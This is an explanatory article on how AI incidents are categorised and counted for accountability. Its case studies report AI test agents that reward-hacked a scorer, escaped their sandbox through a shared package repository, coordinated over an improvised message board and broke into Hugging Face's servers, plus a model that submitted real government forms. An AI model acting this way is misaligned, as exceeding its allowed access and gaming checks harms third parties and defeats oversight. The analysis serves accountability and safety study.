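# What makes a boundary between AI incident categories useful for accountability

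## What incident categories are for

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, contributed to harm or, under some definitions, nearly caused it. Engineers, database editors, regulators, insurers and judges all sort these events into categories, such as a model error, a wrongly set permission, a security flaw or a defective product. If an investigator writes "model error", the company that trained the model has work to do, whereas "misconfiguration" leaves the work to whoever set the system up. Some categories start a legal deadline for telling the authorities, and others determine who owes money. People designed the existing categories for different purposes, and a category that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

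### Events, and flaws in things

The closest thing to a shared international definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm falls under health, a firm's financial loss falls under property, and a developer who trains a model on copyrighted material may cause an incident before anybody has used the model.

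A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put near misses in a separate class, AI hazards, which covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts near misses as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives its working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so the catalogue has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The definition includes alleged harms, and the editors work from news stories and other third-party reports without waiting for a court or an engineer to confirm them.

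Incidents and near misses are events, while vulnerabilities and defects are properties that a product can have for years without anything happening. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker, or an AI agent, can exploit. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public register of software flaws, a fault with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability. In product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. A product can easily have a vulnerability without being defective, or the reverse. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine may be defective even if nobody could hack it, and a security hole that the maker patches in time may never lead to a court case. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents or none, and many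 incidents involve no vulnerability.

### Model, tools and infrastructure

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) Together with the machines they run on, these make three layers. The model layer is the trained model and the outputs or actions it selects. The tooling layer is the software that turns model output into action: agent frameworks, connectors to other programs, permissions, and the prompts that set the task. The infrastructure layer is the servers, networks, credentials, storage and shared services.

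*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

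Every layer contributed to this incident. The model used the live form in place of the practice one. Its tools let it open and submit pages on the public web, and the network let the test connect to the outside. The practice page did not load, which suggests an infrastructure fault, though a wrong address in the tooling would have looked the same. A change in any one layer would probably have prevented the applications. For example, the model could have stopped and reported the missing page, the tool could have accepted only the practice site's address, or the network could have blocked outside connections. An investigator who has to name the layer that failed could therefore defend at least three answers.

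This may not have been an incident. Nobody seems to have been harmed, so under Perset and Aranda's definition it looks like a hazard at most. The editors of the AI Incident Database might accept it as near harm. NIST, NSA and CISA have a category that requires neither harm nor any effect on outsiders, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in a web page telling the model to file them, they would not be a control incident, because the agencies treat actions that an adversary directs as instructed. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is an information system, but a single event can be both.

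### Many hands

Anthropic had built the model and was testing it, so there was little doubt whom to ask. This is rarely as clear in commercial deployments, where the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use) may rent the model from one company, take the agent framework from an open-source project and run both on a third party's servers.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty "many hands" in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. When many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible cause is often far removed from the people who made the decisions behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the four levels at which the 1996 paper located the problem, all of which can be present at once. Companies make software, and often no one person in the company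 is responsible for all the decisions. Inside the company, scattered groups of engineers write separate modules and rely on code from elsewhere. The finished program then interacts with other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware contributes too, so it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault.

Machine learning divides the work among even more people. Cooper and colleagues trace how a model is produced. Some people frame the problem and choose the data, others choose the type of model and train it many times, someone picks the version that scores best, and another group monitors it after release. Bias can enter with the dataset and grow when the developers select a version. Many systems also include a model that another company trained for general use, which is itself the work of many people. If its makers never said clearly what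 it was fit for, they may be partly to blame for a bad application.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and that seems right for a biased classifier. Harms from agents are harder to trace. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the memory systems of current agents may not record enough for an investigator to reconstruct what happened.

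Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The second bears directly on the layers. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but cannot be held accountable. Saying "the model did it" has the same problem. A layer is a place where something went wrong, and somebody still has to find the people who built it, configured it or chose to rely on it.

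### Explaining, fixing and paying

Accountability covers three separate jobs. Someone has to explain what happened, someone has to fix it, and someone may have to pay.

To describe the job of explaining, Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist, and the people harmed usually have a claim to be part of it. The actor must give the forum an explanation, answer its questions and face its judgment, and may be sanctioned.

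Cooper and colleagues distinguish the accountable party, who steps forward to answer, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. Under strict liability, the law can make a party pay even though nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and when they focus only on who must compensate, they overlook much of what responsibility involves.

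The job of fixing a fault falls to whoever controls the faulty part. That may be a volunteer who maintains a free software library, has no money, and is blameless by any ordinary standard.

So the three jobs can fall to three different parties, for reasons that have little to do with fault. Cooper and colleagues mention the ability to pay, the ability to give an explanation and a senior position in an organisation among the grounds for making someone an accountable actor. In the visa case, Anthropic gave the explanation by reporting the episode to the government. A repair could have meant retraining the model, narrowing the tool or closing the network, and in a large company these may be jobs for separate teams. No one appears to have had a loss to claim for.

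These purposes can also conflict. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may set out exactly what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Those details are useful for preventing the next incident, but they are also useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to explain less.

### Who built the classification systems, and why

Vulnerability records exist to get flaws fixed. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit corporation that does research for the government, proposed a common list at a workshop at Purdue University, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Security products then had no shared names for flaws, so two of them could report the same flaw differently and customers had to work out that there was only one. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public that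 September with 321 entries drawn up by a working group. MITRE maintains it and the US Department of Homeland Security sponsors it, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Authorised organisations, many of them the makers of the affected software, assign an identifier to each flaw and publish a record for it. The CVE Foundation (2025), a body concerned with the programme's future, says this lets people and tools be sure they mean the same flaw when they decide what to repair first. The programme's guidance on separating vulnerabilities reflects the aim of getting them fixed, since it tells classifiers to consider whether each is "Independently Fixable" to help decide whether a report describes one or two.

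AI incident databases exist so that people can learn from harm. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AI Incident Database was inspired by the CVE programme in computer security and aims to reduce repeat incidents. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. The OECD runs another large collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news outlets. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that governments and companies can learn from harms in other countries. These databases reproduce only part of the CVE model. A CVE record identifies a product and usually a maker who can patch it, whereas an AI incident entry leads to a story, often without technical detail, and the database's editors cannot order repairs.

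Liability law exists to compensate people who have suffered harm and to deter those who might cause it. Legislatures and courts run it, and a case starts with a loss and uses doctrines of causation to trace it to a party that can pay. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many parties contributed. They reason that when nobody can establish blame, the victim bears the loss as bad luck, whereas holding the party best placed to prevent the harm liable gives that party a motive to take extraordinary care. Software companies have long avoided much of this liability through licence terms that disclaim it, first on shrink-wrapped boxes and later in agreements that users click to accept.

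Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents are more recent, and their aims vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including the policy goal, who reports to whom, how far a risk must have materialised and what happens after a report.

### Five tests for a boundary

The five working tests below are for judging whether a boundary between two incident categories is useful. They are this reference's own, and no standards body has adopted them, but each responds to a difficulty that people have already had when classifying incidents.

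1. Do different classifiers agree? Two competent people with the same file should arrive at the same label. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories overlap, so that reasonable people classify one incident differently. They see no harm in keeping several schemes side by side, since a scheme for causes and a scheme for harms answer different questions. Conflicting definitions worry them more, because a legal definition fixes what somebody is obliged to do.

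2. Does the category point to someone able to change the thing? "Software failure" points to nobody. "The browser tool accepts any address" points to the person who maintains the browser tool.

3. Can the classifier get the evidence? Signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of separate applications, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single one of them can see everything. Automatic monitoring leaves gaps too: in a study of generative AI cloud services that they cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about causes unavoidable. A boundary that depends on the model's step-by-step record of its actions is of little use to an editor who has only a newspaper article.

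4. Can the category record more than one cause? A form with a single box for "cause" would force the investigator of the visa applications to pick one layer and drop the others, and the people in charge of the others would have no reason to change anything.

5. Can an interested party bend it? Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers of robots and autonomous vehicles who shift blame to the human user, and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. A line between "system failure" and "misuse" invites this whenever the manufacturer is the one who draws it. Security has a version of the same problem, since many software makers decide for themselves whether a report about their own product describes a vulnerability.

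These tests conflict. Almost everyone could agree that an event is an "AI system malfunction", but that label wouldn't help anyone repair the system. Finer categories direct incidents to the right engineer more often, but they require more evidence and leave more room for dispute. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone can devise categories that cover every case without overlapping and are still informative. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the label is used. An engineering team can work with a rough label if it leads them to the faulty part, but when a label determines who pays, the opposing party has a strong incentive to exploit its ambiguities.

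## An incident in which the model, its tools and the infrastructure all failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, but the break-in also depended on flaws in another company's software, login credentials that strangers had left on the public internet, and weaknesses at Hugging Face.

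Most of the facts about what happened inside OpenAI come from the company itself. Its technical report appeared on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR took no payment for the review, but OpenAI set the dates it covered (26 June to 13 July) and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response.

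### The test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To learn the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its commercial models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, as it explained in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The test also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviewers that restrain OpenAI's products. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on these evaluations.

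METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. Agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory had an internet connection, which it used to fetch packages and keep copies of them. Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential.

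### Notes, an outage and a rebuild

The trouble began in training, well before the July test. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the repository became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The shared credential let them write there without hacking. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

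On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic caused Artifactory to fail late on 4 July.

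Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that agents had taken over the repository. The responders took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator rights and brought up a fresh copy. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

### The break-in

By 8 July agents were back on the internet, again through Artifactory, and had set up a new message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it over the following days. On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and they used it as a base for later steps. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

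The attack on Hugging Face's own servers began on Saturday 11 July. Agents exploited weaknesses in the way the company processed uploaded datasets, first to obtain secret credentials and then to run their own commands. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

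The agents wanted to fool the program that scored their answers, which they did not need to do. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that in 30 to 40% of them the given vulnerability cannot yield the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

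OpenAI's July statement described the break-in as a search for test solutions, but METR concluded that agents were mostly looking for clues about the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' work for roughly 30%. This evidence is weak because the two motives overlap, METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Still, both accounts describe agents trying to get a score by means that OpenAI had not intended.

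Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

### Two companies, one intruder

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and taken credentials and some internal data. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not know whose agents they were and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

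OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Its discovery began separately on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, where agents were gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of these agents ran on another internal model, which had picked up material left behind by the earlier agents. OpenAI's report treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But while investigating it, responders found an outside account that agents had used to store files, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

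OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. On 28 July OpenAI confirmed that the flawed software was Artifactory and said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's corrected release lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the message board became public only on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at the Black Hat security conference.

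### What failed in each layer

The failure in the model layer is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. OpenAI controlled the training that produced this behavior. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library gained access to the hidden original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI later found in a review that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

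That model had also been trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit of improvising channels, which probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to agents in July. An infrastructure weakness in May therefore helped produce the model behaviour that did the damage two months later. An investigator who files the July break-in under "model" and the May episode under "infrastructure" will miss this connection.

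The line between model and tooling is just as hard to draw. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products, the rate fell more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, the same model can be dangerous or fairly well behaved depending on the prompt and software OpenAI uses with it. But OpenAI calls such results preliminary and does not name the model it tested, and it had told METR that its researchers no longer had access to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

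OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the company's current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the investigation to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, and an incident is easier to catch after it has been studied.

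The infrastructure had several owners. JFrog wrote the flawed code, and since nobody had known of the crucial flaws, OpenAI had no patch to install. But OpenAI chose to put a shared service with an internet connection within reach of agents it was testing for hacking skill. Account holders, or people they trusted, had let valid credentials get onto the public internet. Hugging Face ran the dataset processing that let an outsider's file execute commands. It also had a shared credential with full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Its alerts may also have been slow, since the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend and one of its fixes was to make sure that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

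### The missed warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this earlier: the team's observations in late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage investigation of 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

Responders treated the July event as a break-in, so they closed the hole, replaced the credentials and told the vendor. A label such as "compromised repository" was accurate and led to competent repairs, but responders did not ask why agents had been helping one another to break in, or whether the same agents would try again through another hole once the test restarted. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had come across it in May and June.

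OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The accompanying summary, published the same day, says that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

### Lessons for security, lessons for alignment

The technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend. According to the security chapter, organisations should assume that models will find unknown flaws and chain small weaknesses together, and should protect each system with several independent controls. The alignment chapter covers reward hacking, persistence on tasks that may be impossible, and unplanned communication between agents. OpenAI's remedies include training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions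 from agents without authority over them.

Both chapters are necessary. Stricter isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model that cheats and recruits others to help. If the model had given up on impossible tasks, the flaws in Artifactory would still have been there for somebody else to find. OpenAI now plans a single response process for both kinds of problem, because agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

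OpenAI did not sort the failures by layer, so the placements below are judgements. Several rows could reasonably go under a different layer. The missed warnings were decisions by staff, so they do not belong to any layer.

| Failure | Layer | Who controlled it | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursued a test score by unintended means | Model | OpenAI | Training that rewards stopping when a task is broken |
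| Agents worked for days on tasks that may be impossible | Tooling | ExploitGym's authors (the tasks); OpenAI (the time and computing power) | Removing doubtful tasks, or giving agents a way to report them |
| No production prompts, reviewers or reasoning monitors | Tooling | OpenAI | Lifting only the filters that would spoil the measurement |
| A shared repository linked the sandboxes to one another and to the internet | Infrastructure | OpenAI | Separate access for each agent and no outside connection |
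| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Infrastructure | JFrog | Earlier discovery and repair |
| Valid credentials on the public internet | Infrastructure | The account holders | Finding and cancelling leaked credentials |
| An application at Modal open to anyone | Infrastructure | Modal's customer | Requiring a login |
| Unsafe dataset processing and an over-powerful credential | Infrastructure | Hugging Face | Isolating uploaded files and narrowing the credential's rights |
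| Warnings in May, June and July did not end the runs | None (staff decisions) | OpenAI | Clear rules on who must hear of such behaviour and who can halt a test |

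## Deciding where one incident ends and another begins

Before an investigator can look for the cause of an incident, someone has to decide what the incident includes. OpenAI's agents took over the Artifactory package repository on 26 June. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers followed four days later. If these events were one incident, the restart was a mistake in handling it. If they were two, the first ended with the repair, and the restart helped cause the second.

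The facts support counting this as either one incident or two. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but two days later the agents rebuilt their message board "through a completely different mechanism". They also used a new flaw to reach the internet, which points to a second incident. But agents running on the same research model took part both times, in the same kind of test, and attacked the same piece of software, which suggests that the first incident had only paused.

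The choice of starting point also affects how fast the response looks. JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, praises OpenAI in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) for running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That fits if the first event was the outage late on 4 July. The repair took ten days counting from the takeover on 26 June, and about six weeks counting from the escape to the internet in late May.

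### Flaws that someone could fix separately

The CVE programme counts flaws, whether or not anybody has used them to do harm. Version 4.2.0 of its rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The organisations that assign identifiers, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), first work out how many vulnerabilities a report describes and then give each one an identifier. The main counting rule reads: "CNAs SHOULD assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities." In these rules, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation.

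Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an earlier version of the guidance, two bugs are independently fixable if the maker could fix one without fixing the other, whether or not it did so. A common sign is that the bugs affect different versions of the product.

Some faults fail this test because one depends on the other. In an example from the current rules, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory (a buffer overflow) only when an integer overflow has already produced a wrong number, so CNAs should count the pair as one vulnerability. But if the maker could repair each flaw in a chain alone, each gets its own record, even if an attacker needs all of them to get in.

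If many products include the same faulty library, the CNA "MUST NOT assign more than one CVE ID", because the flaw is in the shared code. If two companies made the same mistake in code they wrote separately, each product should get its own identifier. When products share only a specification, such as a published protocol, the CNA assigns just one identifier if there is no secure way to implement it. If there is a secure way, each known faulty implementation gets its own identifier.

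Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign one identifier if it cannot tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, but several if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code. It may later split a record and assign new numbers, or merge records. When it merges records, it must reject the redundant ones, taking into account which came first and how widely people already use each number. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. The rules treat the number of vulnerabilities as a matter for the CNA's judgement, so two careful CNAs could reach different totals.

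JFrog is a CNA, and its list for Artifactory illustrates the rule. JFrog published 13 records on 27 July 2026, nine of which give version 7.161.15 as the limit of the affected versions. JFrog could ship the repairs together and still count nine flaws, because the test is whether its engineers could have fixed each one separately. According to ToolsLib (2026), the eight records credited to OpenAI belong to this release. JFrog numbered these flaws under the previous version of the rules, but the revision history lists no change to the counting rule.

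### Harmful events

The AI Incident Database counts events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions that an editor asks before creating an entry:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to produce the harm? Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
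4. Was there harm or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors can record an incident. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because the safeguard worked. This keeps the database manageable but leaves it with few examples of successful safeguards.

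The editors distinguish four kinds of material. A *report* is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An *incident* is the event that one or more reports describe. An *issue* is a hazard that has not yet led to an event, such as a paper showing that a type of model is open to an attack nobody has carried out. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms. The database groups variants under the first incident, so one incident entry can cover a chatbot that fails a thousand people in the same way.

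When a new article arrives, the editor first checks whether the database already covers the event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident. Reports of a resulting lawsuit, recall or apology also belong to that incident. If the event is new, the editor considers whether it is a variant of an existing incident. If the system, cause or harm differs too much, the editor creates a new incident and links it to the existing one where that helps. Editors can depart from this when grouping repeated events would hide important differences between them.

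A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. A single event within it can also have its own entry if it has, say, its own victim and date. Readers can then easily find both the campaign and its important events, but anyone who adds up the entries may count the same harm twice.

These rules respond to problems editors have met in practice. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since the accusations left families in severe financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

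Repeated failures can also be hard to separate into incidents. The database has several entries for crashes involving the same models of self-driving car. Some have clearly different causes, such as unexpected braking on a motorway and a misread stop sign. But news reports and official investigations often group crashes without giving enough technical detail to tell their causes apart, so the editor cannot apply the variant test, which requires knowing the cause.

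Some harms have no identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. It is hard to say that any one viewer suffered harm, although the effect on public debate could be serious. The database records each such case as a single incident, and its editors admit that such incidents are among the hardest to compare with others.

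When an incident's date is uncertain, editors follow a fixed order of fallbacks. They prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date harm first occurred in a longer episode, then the earliest event in a bounded series. If they can establish none of these, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. This order makes entries more consistent, but a chart of incidents over time will still mix dates of harm with dates of discovery.

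### Occurrences and injuries

Many insurance policies set a limit and a deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays) for each "occurrence", so insurers and their customers argue about how many occurrences there were. Courts have counted them sometimes by cause and sometimes by effect.

*Appalachian Insurance v. Liberty Mutual*, decided by a US federal appeals court in 1982, is a leading case on the cause test. Liberty Mutual had settled a claim by female employees over discriminatory employment policies and wanted its own insurer to reimburse it. The court found a single occurrence, even though many women had suffered losses, because their injuries came from "one proximate, uninterrupted, and continuing cause", the company's policies.

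The English Court of Appeal counted accidents by their effects in *South Staffordshire Tramways v. Sickness and Accident Assurance Association* (1891). A tramcar overturned and injured forty passengers. The policy paid up to £250 for "any one accident", and the court held that each passenger had suffered a separate accident, so the company could recover far more than £250. Most American courts now count by cause, though the wording of a policy can override either rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers of the World Trade Center disputed whether two aircraft hitting two towers made one occurrence or two. Insurers who had agreed to a form that treated "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence were liable for only one. A jury found two occurrences for a group of insurers whose terms did not define the word.

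Neither side in such disputes always benefits from counting more occurrences. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million per occurrence after a $1 million deductible, and an AI agent harms five companies. If each company loses $4 million, the policyholder gets $10 million for one occurrence and $15 million for five. If each loses $800,000, the policyholder gets $3 million for one occurrence and nothing for five, because every loss is below the deductible. A policyholder could therefore argue for one incident this year and five the next, even if its systems failed in the same way both times.

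Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, has to decide whether a victim has one injury or several. The leading case is *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1952. Landers claimed that salt water from two companies' pipelines had flowed into his lake at about the same time and killed his fish. The companies had acted independently, and nobody could tell which company had killed which fish. The court treated the loss as one indivisible injury and allowed him to sue both companies together for all of it. Under the earlier Texas rule, he would have had to prove each company's share, which was practically impossible.

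### Four different totals for July 2026

The CVE rule gives eight, if one accepts the number of Artifactory records credited to OpenAI. The agents probably did not use exactly eight flaws in the break-in, and JFrog's list does not identify the ones they used. Another record from the same day describes a flaw that let ordinary users obtain an administrator's token. It closely matches the takeover of 26 June as OpenAI describes it, and it affects a different range of versions from the nine.

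Other flaws could raise the total. OpenAI's technical report describes at least three distinct techniques that agents used against Hugging Face's dataset processing. The older counting rules did not allow identifiers for flaws found only in an online service, but the current rules do and provide a tag for such records. The reward hacking would not get a record, because CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, and OpenAI never released the research model. The leaked credentials and the decision to let the June test continue would not get records either, because they are not flaws in a product.

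The AI Incident Database has one entry for these events, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. It lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties and 11 July as the date, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's statement that the intrusion had happened over a weekend. But the harm to OpenAI began with the June takeover of its repository. If the entry covers that harm, the date should probably be earlier under the database's own rule. If it does not, the takeover may need its own entry. The takeover would not be a variant of Incident 1604, because disrupting a service inside OpenAI is a different harm from breaching another company. Agents also took over a Modal customer's application on 9 July. That event could have its own entry under the campaign rule, because it has its own victim, date and press coverage.

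The OECD's automated monitor has two entries that cover the same breach of Hugging Face. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July and lists only Hugging Face as a victim. The second, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), came a week later and added four other platforms. The new victims might have justified entries of their own, but an analyst who counted these two entries as separate incidents would count the Hugging Face breach twice.

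In insurance, the number of occurrences depends on whether a court counts by cause or by effect. Counting by cause, a court could find one occurrence by tracing all the outside losses to OpenAI's decision to run the test with a shared repository that was connected to the internet. If OpenAI's own losses from the June takeover are included, there might be two, because the repair and restart might have interrupted the cause. Counting by effect gives up to five occurrences, one for Hugging Face and one for each of the four accounts on other services if its owner suffered a loss. For Hugging Face's own claim, tort law would probably recognise one injury. OpenAI's agents, the flaws in Artifactory and the leaked credentials all contributed to the same breach, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out how much of the clean-up bill each one caused.

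| Rule | What it counts | Total | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws the maker could fix separately | 8 | Records for Hugging Face's weaknesses, or a count of only the flaws the agents used |
| AI Incident Database | Harmful events | 1 | Separate entries for the June takeover or for Modal's customer |
| Insurance, by cause | Uninterrupted causes | 1 or 2 | Whether the repair in early July broke the chain |
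| Insurance, by effect | Parties that suffered a loss | Up to 5 | Proof of each loss, and whether the policy covers OpenAI's own |
| Tort | Injuries to one victim that nobody can divide | 1 for Hugging Face | Evidence tying particular costs to one contributor |

### Repair, learning and payment

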